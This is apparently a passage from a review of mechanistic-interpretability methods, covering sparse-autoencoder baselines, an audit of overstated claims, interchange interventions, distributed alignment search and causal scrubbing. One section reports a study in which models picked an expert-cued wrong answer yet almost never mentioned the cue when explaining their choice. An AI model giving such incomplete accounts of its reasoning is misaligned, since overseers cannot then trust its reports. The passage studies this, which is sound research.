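If random directions do nearly as well as learned ones, good scores cannot show that an SAE has found the directions the model uses. But the soft-frozen baseline, which came closest to the trained SAEs on interpretability, is only partly random. A direction with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can have a similarity of up to 0.6 to any direction at right angles to that point. In Luo and colleagues' steering experiments, even partly aligned vectors had most of the real vector's effect, so a soft-frozen feature can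 learn a good deal. The two stricter baselines are better evidence, though each still trains half of the SAE.

Korznikov and colleagues also tested SAEs on artificial data whose true features they knew. They generated 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space and made each activation from about 20 of them. They gave the SAEs the correct number of features and the correct number active at a time. When some directions were much more common than others, as is typical of real features, all four SAE designs reconstructed about 71 per cent of the variance. Three designs recovered only 7 to 9 per cent of the true directions, nearly all of them among the most common. The fourth, TopK, recovered 43 per cent.

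When all directions were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9 per cent of the 3,200 directions, while another design recovered only 3. Failure is therefore avoidable, but the other designs' reconstruction scores did not reveal it. The recovery rates may not apply to language models, because the artificial data, with 20 active directions in 100 dimensions, are more crowded than any of the SAEs that Korznikov and colleagues trained on Gemma, where at most 320 features were active in 2,304 dimensions.

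*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, another 2025 paper by Méloux and colleagues, argues more generally that interpretability methods can produce plausible explanations of spurious patterns, according to a summary by Lan and colleagues. The title refers to a 2009 brain-imaging study in which Bennett and colleagues found apparent brain activity in a dead fish because they tested a huge number of locations without correcting for multiple comparisons. Méloux and colleagues want researchers to treat an explanation as a statistical inference, with a measure of uncertainty and a test against stated alternatives.

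The right baseline depends on the claim. For a claim that training produced a feature, it is an untrained network. For a claim that an SAE found the model's own features, it is an SAE with random directions. The claim that BERT's neurons are natural units of meaning needed a comparison with random directions in the trained model. An untrained BERT would not have tested that claim, because neurons and random directions might both look less meaningful there.

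### An audit of 186 claims

A study can choose its cases fairly, include good baselines and still overstate its result. Joshi and colleagues tried to measure how often this happens in interpretability papers. They collected 186 claims from 50 papers published between 2021 and 2026. They scored each claim twice on Pearl's ladder of association, intervention and counterfactuals, once for what the method could establish and once for what the wording implied. A claim had a gap if its wording was on a higher rung than its method.

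A researcher who patches some attention heads has evidence from an intervention. The codebook places the phrase "the circuit" one rung above that evidence, because it implies that no other circuit does the same job. If a researcher reports only a probe's accuracy but writes that the model "encodes" a property, the wording is two rungs above the evidence.

Of the 185 claims that could be scored, 99 had a gap (53.5 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 44 to 63 per cent), and 23 of those gaps were two rungs. Gaps were equally common in abstracts and elsewhere, so lack of space does not seem to be the reason. They were most common in papers on circuit discovery, at 64 per cent on average, and least common in papers on practical applications, at 35 per cent. Joshi and colleagues cite the study of Gemini's cyberattack probes as a model of careful wording because it reports how well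 the probes performed without claiming to explain the mechanism.

The confidence interval around the 53.5 per cent figure greatly understates its uncertainty, because it accounts only for which papers were chosen. Claude Opus 4.5 extracted and scored the claims under human oversight, and 84 per cent of the 43 claims checked against the original papers needed no correction. When Joshi and colleagues ran the same model again with a single fixed prompt, the share of claims with a gap fell to 41.9 per cent. Across all the models they tried, it ranged from 34 to 66 per cent.

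The models agreed fairly well about the methods but less well about the wording. Joshi and colleagues had set a requirement in advance that the agreement score be above 0.6, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. The models reached 0.66 for methods but 0.56 for wording. All seven main models gave the same wording score to only 34 per cent of claims.

Part of the disagreement comes from words that researchers use in more than one way. "The circuit" can mean the only circuit or just the one the paper has been discussing. When Joshi and colleagues stopped counting gaps that depended only on "the" or on a conventional verb, the share fell to 47.0 per cent. They classify one of these verbs, "encodes", inconsistently. Their codebook treats it as a counterfactual claim, but their checklist for researchers gives "X encodes Y" as an example of a claim about association. A probing paper that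 used the word would therefore have the largest possible gap under the codebook and none under the checklist.

Joshi and colleagues warn against citing the result as evidence that interpretability findings are untrustworthy. They measured how a reader might interpret the wording, and did not check whether the findings were correct or what the researchers had meant. One paper in their sample claimed to have fully reverse-engineered an algorithm, which its methods could not establish, but several other groups have replicated its results. The audit does support the weaker conclusion that readers cannot reliably infer what kind of experiment a researcher ran from verbs such as "encodes" or "computes", since even coders with a written guide often disagreed about what such wording implies.

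The checklist asks researchers to write down what they measured, which rung their method reaches and which rung their claim requires. If the claim requires a higher rung than the method reaches, they should either run a stronger test or weaken the wording. They should also list the explanations they have not ruled out, the variations they tried, and the models and tasks to which the result applies. This would have helped with the attribution graphs, where "in the cases we examined" could have replaced "routinely".

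### Proposals for auditing and replication

A checklist relies on researchers to check their own work, but Lan and colleagues want outsiders to do more of the checking. At the ACL conference in July 2026, they proposed an online platform where anyone could post replications, failed replications, criticisms and partial results, linked to the relevant papers. Researchers already share such material in forum posts and private messages, but it is hard to find and easily lost. Useful practices from the platform would gradually become written guidelines, and a tracking system would record which experiments and assumptions each claim depends on.

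Lan and colleagues' first guidelines address selection and missing baselines. To catch cherry-picking, an auditor would check whether the researchers evaluated a random or complete set of cases and reported the failures. Another guideline requires running the method on a random model or on scrambled labels and confirming that the results get worse. Lan and colleagues are encouraged by biology, where researchers agreed on the minimum that a report of a gene-expression experiment must contain so that others can interpret and repeat the experiment.

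They motivate the proposal with two peer-reviewed studies, by Chughtai and colleagues (2023) and Stander and colleagues (2024), that gave conflicting explanations of how a network performs the same task. In 2025, a third study found that both were partly right, but that their results couldn't be compared directly because their methods differed. Resolving the conflict took a common framework, since rerunning each experiment might have confirmed both results.

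Replicating an experiment on the same hand-picked prompts can reveal coding errors or results that depend on chance, but it doesn't test whether the result holds for other prompts. Miller and colleagues learned more about the indirect object circuit by changing the ablation method, and Bolukbasi and colleagues learned more about BERT's neurons by changing the text. Second Look Research now aims to produce open-source replications of interpretability and AI safety studies. Lan and colleagues mention this organisation as a response to the field's reproducibility problems, but give no results from it. They also say that nobody should trust an auditing system, including the one they propose, until people have tested and refined it in practice.

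## Interchange tests, causal scrubbing and rival explanations

Most ablation experiments test whether performance drops without a component, or holds steady without the rest of the network. This is weak evidence for an explanation because many wrong explanations imply the same result. Interchange interventions are a stricter test, in which researchers swap part of an activation between two inputs and check whether the network gives the specific new answer that the explanation predicts. In causal scrubbing, they simultaneously make every swap that the explanation implies should be harmless, and measure how much of the performance remains.

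### Swapping a partial sum

Suppose a network adds three digits, $x$, $y$ and $z$. A researcher thinks it first computes $S = x + y$ and then adds $z$, and that one subspace (a set of directions) in a middle layer holds $S$. To test this, the researcher runs the network on a base input, $1+2+3$, and a source input, $4+5+1$, whose correct answers are 6 and 10. The researcher then reruns the base input but overwrites the subspace with its contents from the source run. If the hypothesis is right, the network now has a partial sum of 9 and a last digit of 3, so it should answer 12.

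Neither input has 12 as its answer, which makes the prediction hard to satisfy by accident. Other hypotheses about the subspace lead to other answers:

| What the subspace holds | Answer after the swap |
|---|---|
| The first partial sum, $x+y$ | 9 + 3 = 12 |
| The first digit only | 4 + 2 + 3 = 9 |
| The sum of the last two digits, $y+z$ | 1 + 6 = 7 |
| The total | 10 |
| Nothing that the network uses | 6 |

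Researchers repeat the swap on many pairs of inputs and report how well the network's answers match the predicted ones. This score is called interchange intervention accuracy. According to *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025), a perfect score for every variable means that every possible intervention has the same effect on the network as on the proposed algorithm.

Even then, at least one rival explanation remains. The subspace might hold $x$ and $y$ separately, and the network might add them later, since copying both digits also gives $4+5+3=12$. The researcher should therefore try to swap $x$ alone at the same layer. If the answer changes to 9, $x$ is still separately available there, and the network may not have added anything yet.

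Stanford AI Lab's *Seeking human-intelligible explanations* traces the method to work from 2020 on how transformers reason about new combinations of negation and related words. Atticus Geiger and colleagues then developed the theory of causal abstraction behind it. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2025) presents this theory as a foundation for mechanistic interpretability. It describes the field's aim as finding intelligible algorithms that faithfully simplify a network's low-level details.

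### Finding a variable spread over several neurons

A network can spread a variable across several neurons. For example, suppose a layer has two neurons with activations $S+2z$ and $S-2z$, and the next layer adds three quarters of the first to one quarter of the second to get $S+z$. The activations are $(9,-3)$ on the base input and $(11,7)$ on the source input. Replacing the base value of $S$ with the source value should change the output to 12, but swapping only the first neuron gives 7.5 and swapping only the second gives 8.5. A researcher who tested only single neurons would wrongly conclude that the layer does not hold the partial sum $S$.

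But the two activations always add up to $2S$, so $S$ lies along the diagonal. Copying the source's component along the diagonal adds 6 to both neurons. The activations become $(15,3)$, and the network outputs 12.

Distributed alignment search (DAS), the method that Makelov and colleagues used to look for the name-position signal in GPT-2, finds such directions by gradient descent. As Grant and colleagues describe it, DAS applies an invertible transformation to the activation and divides the result into a block of coordinates for each variable, plus a leftover block for everything that does not affect the behaviour. If the transformation is a rotation $R$, and $D$ selects the block for the variable under test, the swap is

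$$h' = R^\top\big[(I-D)\,R\,h_{\text{base}} + D\,R\,h_{\text{source}}\big].$$

The search adjusts $R$ until the swaps produce the predicted answers, without changing the network's weights. In the original method, researchers tried different block sizes by hand. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023), a study of the language model Alpaca, replaces that manual search with a learned mask, which gives each coordinate a number between 0 and 1 that determines how much of the source to copy.

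*Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023), which introduced DAS, reports perfect alignments in two experiments. One network seemed to represent whether two things were equal, and another whether one word entails another, as "puppy" entails "dog". A further search showed that the supposed entailment variable broke down into representations of the two words' identities, while the equality variable did not break down in this way. The perfect alignments alone had not revealed this difference.

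### Scrubbing away whatever should not matter

Causal scrubbing tests predictions that nothing will change, unlike an interchange intervention, which tests a predicted change. Lawrence Chan and colleagues at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, proposed causal scrubbing in 2022. *Causal Scrubbing* defines a hypothesis as a simplified diagram of the computation and a statement of which part of the network corresponds to each part of the diagram.

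In its main example, the input is a list of three numbers. Under the hypothesis, component A checks whether the first number is greater than 3, B does the same for the second, and D checks whether either condition holds. The third number and a component C play no part. If this is correct, A's activations on the inputs $(5,6,7)$ and $(8,0,4)$ should be interchangeable, because the first number exceeds 3 in both. An experimenter should also be able to replace C's activation with its activation on any other input.

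The procedure works backwards from the output. For each component that matters, it picks a random input on which the corresponding variable has the same value, then does the same for that component's inputs. Components that should not matter get activations from a random input, which keeps their values in the usual range and breaks only the link to the current input. A single run can therefore combine activations from dozens of inputs. For the three-digit network, one allowed swap would take the partial sum for $1+2+3$ from a run on $0+3+8$, and the answer should still be 6.

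The score compares the loss after scrubbing with the ordinary loss and the loss when the labels are shuffled:

$$100 \times \frac{L_{\text{shuffled}} - L_{\text{scrubbed}}}{L_{\text{shuffled}} - L_{\text{model}}}.$$

Redwood Research tested a small transformer that judges whether a string of parentheses is balanced. In the basic hypothesis, two attention heads check that the string starts with an opening parenthesis and has equal numbers of both kinds, while a third head checks that the nesting depth never becomes negative. Adding an account of how the first two heads work gave a score of 88 per cent, adding one for the third head instead gave 84, and adding both gave 72. More detailed hypotheses permit more swaps, so they have more opportunities to fail.

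The second test concerned induction heads, which continue repeated text. If "Harry Potter" appeared earlier, an induction head promotes "Potter" after the next "Harry". The standard explanation is that the head looks for earlier tokens preceded by the current one. That hypothesis recovered only 35 per cent of a two-layer model's performance on text where induction was likely to help. Letting the head match three consecutive tokens, and allowing information through several other routes, raised the figure to 86 per cent.

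The increase is less impressive than it looks, because allowing more routes reduces the number of swaps. A hypothesis under which every detail matters would allow no swaps and so score 100 per cent, as would a circuit that includes the whole network.

It is also unclear what counts as a good score. In comments on the post, one of the developers admitted they had been wrong to think they knew how to interpret the percentages. An explanation that recovers half of the performance could be mostly right with minor omissions, or too incomplete to be useful. In a later review, one of the developers described the negative results as the project's core contribution and reported that they led the team to abandon interpretability a few months later. A researcher in the same discussion had more success with tiny networks, finding that published explanations of modular arithmetic held up well under scrubbing.

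### Errors that cancel out

A false hypothesis can get a perfect score in causal scrubbing if scrubbing helps on some inputs as much as it hurts on others. *Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing* demonstrates this with artificial computations whose true structure is known. The method identified correct hypotheses and could measure how wrong some others were, but it could not reject every false one.

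To see how errors can cancel, take a model that answers 100 yes-or-no questions. It gets 60 of them right by itself. On the other 40 it copies a hint in the prompt, which is correct half the time, so it gets 80 right in total. Now suppose that a researcher claims that the model ignores the hints. Scrubbing replaces the activation for each hint with one from a random question. If "yes" and "no" are equally common, the random hints are also correct on about 20 of the 40 questions:

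| Questions | Number | Right before scrubbing | Right after scrubbing, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model ignores the hint | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Model copies a correct hint | 20 | 20 | 10 |
| Model copies a wrong hint | 20 | 0 | 10 |
| All | 100 | 80 | 80 |

The scrubbed model recovers 100 per cent of the performance when measured by accuracy, although the hints determined 40 of its answers and scrubbing changed about 20. Comparing the scrubbed and original answers question by question would expose the error. Averaging a circuit's logit differences before dividing hides errors in the same way.

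Redwood Research anticipated related failures. A hypothesis that leaves out inhibitory parts, such as the negative name movers in the indirect object circuit, can overestimate how well the remaining parts perform the task. Two features that always occur together in the data permit the same swaps, so scrubbing cannot distinguish a detector of one from a detector of the other. The method also cannot test swaps for which the dataset has no matching input.

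Redwood Research suggests letting an adversary add details to the hypothesis, chosen to change the score as much as possible. In the example above, the missing detail is that the hint matters on 40 questions. Adding it would leave the score at 80 right answers, so an adversary that looks only at the average would have no reason to do so. The method seems better suited to detecting missing inhibitory parts than exact cancellation, which requires a different measure.

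### Many explanations for one network

In the cases so far, a false hypothesis passed because the measure was too coarse. Several hypotheses may also pass every test a researcher can run. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux and colleagues distinguish two strategies for finding an explanation. The first isolates a circuit and then interprets it. The second, which includes DAS, starts with an algorithm and searches the network for its variables.

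Méloux and colleagues applied both strategies to small networks trained on functions of true-or-false inputs, where they could enumerate the candidate explanations. Neither strategy gave a unique answer. Different circuits reproduced the same behaviour, and a single circuit had several valid interpretations. Several algorithms aligned with the same network, and one algorithm could align with different subspaces.

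Some of these rival explanations may be harmless. A network that computes exclusive-or might check that at least one input is true and that they are not both true, or it might check for each of the two cases where only one input is true. The output is the same under both explanations for all four input combinations, so an engineer who only needs to predict the output can use either. The difference matters when someone wants to edit an intermediate step or reuse the explanation in a larger network. Méloux and colleagues accept that predicting and controlling a network may not require a unique explanation, but suggest that understanding it might require stricter criteria.

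Sutter and colleagues (2025) proved a more damaging result in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*. Under assumptions they consider reasonable, any network can be matched to any algorithm if the map between activations and variables can be arbitrarily complicated. The definition of causal abstraction allows such maps because it does not require the map to be a rotation, or even simple.

The three-digit network shows roughly how this can happen. Suppose it adds the last two digits first and never computes $x+y$. A sufficiently complicated map can decode the base input, $1+2+3$, and the source input, $4+5+1$, from their activations, and then replace the base activation with the one for $4+5+3$. The network answers 12, as predicted, because it adds those digits correctly regardless of the order it uses. The result looks like evidence that the network computes $x+y$, even though the map computed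 that sum.

Sutter and colleagues also fitted flexible maps to language models with random weights. On the indirect object task, which these models could not do, the maps reached 100 per cent interchange intervention accuracy. A sufficiently powerful map can read almost anything from the activations, as a sufficiently powerful probe can, and can also write the predicted answer into them.

The usual reply is to restrict the map, most often to a rotation. A rotation cannot look up each input in a table, so success is better evidence about the network. But the restriction assumes that the network stores its variables linearly, so the search would miss a variable stored in an exclusive-or code. The restriction also doesn't rule out every rival explanation. If two neurons hold $x$ and $y$, and the next layer adds them, swapping along the diagonal between them transfers $x+y$ perfectly. Because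 addition is linear, the search would find a partial sum in a layer that has not added anything. Equality is not a weighted sum of its inputs, so the perfect alignment for equality is more informative than a similar result for addition would be.

Another reply is to test the map on new inputs. A researcher could leave $4+5$ out when fitting the map, then check swaps that involve that pair. This would catch a map that had memorised the training examples, but a flexible map that had learned to add would still pass, so the researcher also needs the random-weights control that Makelov and colleagues used.

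Joshi and colleagues recommend stating the assumptions under which the evidence would support only one answer. They give the example of sparse shift autoencoders, which learn from pairs of texts that differ in several unknown concepts. The method provably recovers the concepts, apart from their order and scale, if they vary in enough different ways across the pairs, but it cannot separate sentiment from topic, for example, if the two always change together. Researchers can at least use this guarantee to decide what kind of data to collect.

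### Moving a head's activation to another prompt

A test on new inputs can also check whether an activation keeps its supposed meaning in a new prompt. *Necessary, Decodable and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable* examines attention heads in three language models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, using tasks on arithmetic, comparisons, digit properties, dates and clock times. It looks for heads that pass three common tests: removing them damages one kind of task, their activations reveal what the prompt requests, and restoring their original activations repairs the damage. It then moves their activations from a prompt that requests one operation to a matched prompt that requests another.

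In Qwen2.5-7B, one head seemed well suited to questions about clock times. It belonged to a set of five heads whose removal lowered the log-probability of the right answer by 1.875, compared with at most 0.486 on other tasks. Restoring this head's activation at the prompt's tokens repaired 82 per cent of the damage from ablating it, while restoring it at the answer's tokens repaired only 6 per cent. These results may suggest that the head detects the request and signals the rest of the model to add.

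Moving the head's activation from an addition prompt to a subtraction prompt raised the log-probability of the addition prompt's answer by 1.209. A control patch between prompts requesting the same operation raised the score more, by 1.338. The activation evidently carried something about the other prompt, but there was no sign that it specifically carried the instruction to add. The main results list eight heads or sets of heads whose effect came from the prompt's tokens, and none transferred an operation cleanly.

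The negative results are informative only if the test can find a state that would transfer. In one positive control, a vector known to represent a task raised Qwen's success rate on an incomplete prompt from 0.267 to 0.800. The same vector had no effect when the prompt explicitly requested a different task, as it does in the main experiment. In another control, three tiny transformers learned to add and subtract. One developed a compact state that could override the request in 94 per cent of cases, against 33 per cent for the best random control, but this state was in the residual stream, not an attention head.

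The heads may therefore carry the requested operation, but the explicit request elsewhere in the new prompt overrides it. The study acknowledges this possibility and reports that it ran the full test on only about 8 of the 15 combinations of model and task. A head can also help select an operation in its own prompt even if its activation doesn't work in other prompts. The results are therefore much stronger evidence against such a head being a portable "addition" signal than against its having a role in addition.

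The study also found a direction in Qwen that distinguished addition from subtraction inside expressions such as $(a \pm b) \times c$. Adding it never produced the other operation's answer, either in 32 trials switching from addition to subtraction or in 32 switching the other way. With so few trials, the true success rate for each switch could still be as high as about 11 per cent, but a large effect is unlikely at the layer and strengths tested.

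### A control with the labels scrambled

*What Would Falsify It?* applies a similar standard to models' explanations of their own answers. Each multiple-choice question included a sentence saying that a domain expert had chosen a particular wrong option. This cue raised the rate at which three models chose that option by 64 to 68 percentage points, but when asked to explain their choice, the models almost never mentioned the expert. The study tests whether the computation that produces the explanation still uses the cue, even though the text omits it.

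The three usual kinds of evidence each had an innocent alternative, so the study matched each with its own control:

| Evidence | Alternative explanation | Control |
|---|---|---|
| A few components carry most of the effect | They matter for producing text in general | Equally important components of the same type and layer |
| Patching from the answer changes the explanation | Any foreign activation would change it | Activations from a run with a different cue or a neutral one |
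| A direction predicts the cue | The information is there but unused | A direction fitted to scrambled cue labels |

None of the three kinds of evidence passed its control in the three main models. The closest to passing was a direction that predicted the cue with an $R^2$ of 0.95. Intervening on it had a larger effect than intervening on a random direction matched to the geometry of the activations, for all three random seeds. But a direction fitted in the same way to scrambled labels reproduced 61 to 76 per cent of the effect with edits of comparable size, so most of the effect did not depend on which option the expert had named.

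Scrambled labels are a strict control, perhaps sometimes too strict. Luo and colleagues found that some of their relabelled steering vectors still pointed mostly in the original direction. If that happened here, part of what the control reproduced could be the real effect of the cue. The remaining 24 to 39 per cent might also reflect the cue. The study therefore concludes only that use of the cue is "not established", and does not claim that the models don't use it.

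A fourth model passed one of the tests, but the real and control edits differed in size, and changing the cue also changed whether the cue agreed with the answer. The study reports the pass with both problems and leaves its criterion unchanged. The controls and decision rules were fixed in advance, the intervention sites were chosen before any effects were seen, and each final test set was analysed once.

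### Whether a correct location helps

If a fact is stored in a particular layer, that layer should be the best place to edit it, so editing success might help settle disputes about location. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase et al., 2023) tested this by comparing the results of causal tracing with how well editing the weights of different layers overwrote the fact. Causal tracing corrupts the prompt with noise, then restores activations one place at a time to see where the model recovers the fact.

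The tracing results gave almost no indication of which layer would be best to edit. The layer's number alone predicted editing success far better. In one variant of the editing problem, success was somewhat related to the tracing results, but the choice of layer still mattered much more.

This does not prove that causal tracing finds the wrong place, because an edit can override a fact after the model has retrieved it. A successful edit does not prove that the fact was in the edited layer either, as Makelov and colleagues' patches in GPT-2 XL also suggest. Tracing and editing test different things, so researchers who use tracing to choose where to edit need separate evidence that this works.

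Methods are easier to compare when everyone uses the same tasks and scores. Mueller and colleagues introduced the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB) for this purpose in 2025, with four tasks and five models. One of its two tracks compares methods for finding circuits. The other compares methods for finding a variable within an activation, and scores them with interchange interventions.

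In the circuit track, the best methods estimated each connection's effect from gradients or learned which parts to keep. In the variable track, DAS did best, while SAE features were no better than ordinary neurons. This is disappointing for SAEs, whose main purpose is to provide better units than neurons. But DAS has an advantage because it trains on the same kind of swap that the benchmark uses for scoring. Its success shows that supervision helps find a subspace with the desired effect, but it doesn't show whether other subspaces in the network would do equally well.

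### Networks with few connections

Researchers can also train a network to be easier to explain. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI trained small models on Python code while forcing most of their weights to be zero. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero, so each neuron had few connections to trace. For each of 20 simple tasks, they looked for the smallest circuit that kept the loss at a chosen level when every other part was fixed at its average activation. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in an ordinary model that predicted text equally well.

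One circuit closes a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. An early MLP has one neuron that detects an opening quotation mark and another that distinguishes single from double. A later attention head uses the first neuron to find the mark and the second to copy its type. The whole circuit has 12 nodes and 9 edges. The circuits passed tests of sufficiency and necessity. In the necessity test, removing them while leaving the rest of the network intact severely damaged performance.

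The best evidence comes from a circuit that tracks how deeply a list is nested. Gao and colleagues found that it detects opening brackets and averages the result over all the preceding text, instead of counting them. If so, a long list should dilute the average and make a nested list look flat. They tested this on the full model, with nothing removed, and it failed to close long nested lists correctly. Unmatched brackets in an earlier comment caused the opposite error, as the explanation also predicts. A plausible rival explanation, that the model counts brackets, predicts different results on these new inputs.

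The long-list trick also worked on ordinary models of similar ability. Those models may use a similar mechanism, but other mechanisms could also fail on long lists. Gao and colleagues chose the three circuits they studied closely because the circuits looked simple, and they spent about a day on each. The method needs 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as ordinary training to reach the same ability, so it is unlikely to produce a leading model.

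Even these circuits do not fully pass causal scrubbing. Activations that should represent the same thing were not always interchangeable, partly because some carry information in their exact size. Gao and colleagues also report that a test that replaces the supposedly irrelevant parts with random natural activations was "much harder to satisfy than mean ablation". Mean ablation removes the variation in those parts, including any that interferes with the circuit, whereas resampling keeps the variation and scrambles it.

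Gao and colleagues defend mean ablation by arguing that unnatural activations should hurt a circuit far more often than they help it. This is plausible, and the small circuits also work on new inputs, which independently supports the explanation. But mean ablation can still hide a dependence on parts outside the circuit, and Gao and colleagues think that full confidence will require some form of causal scrubbing.
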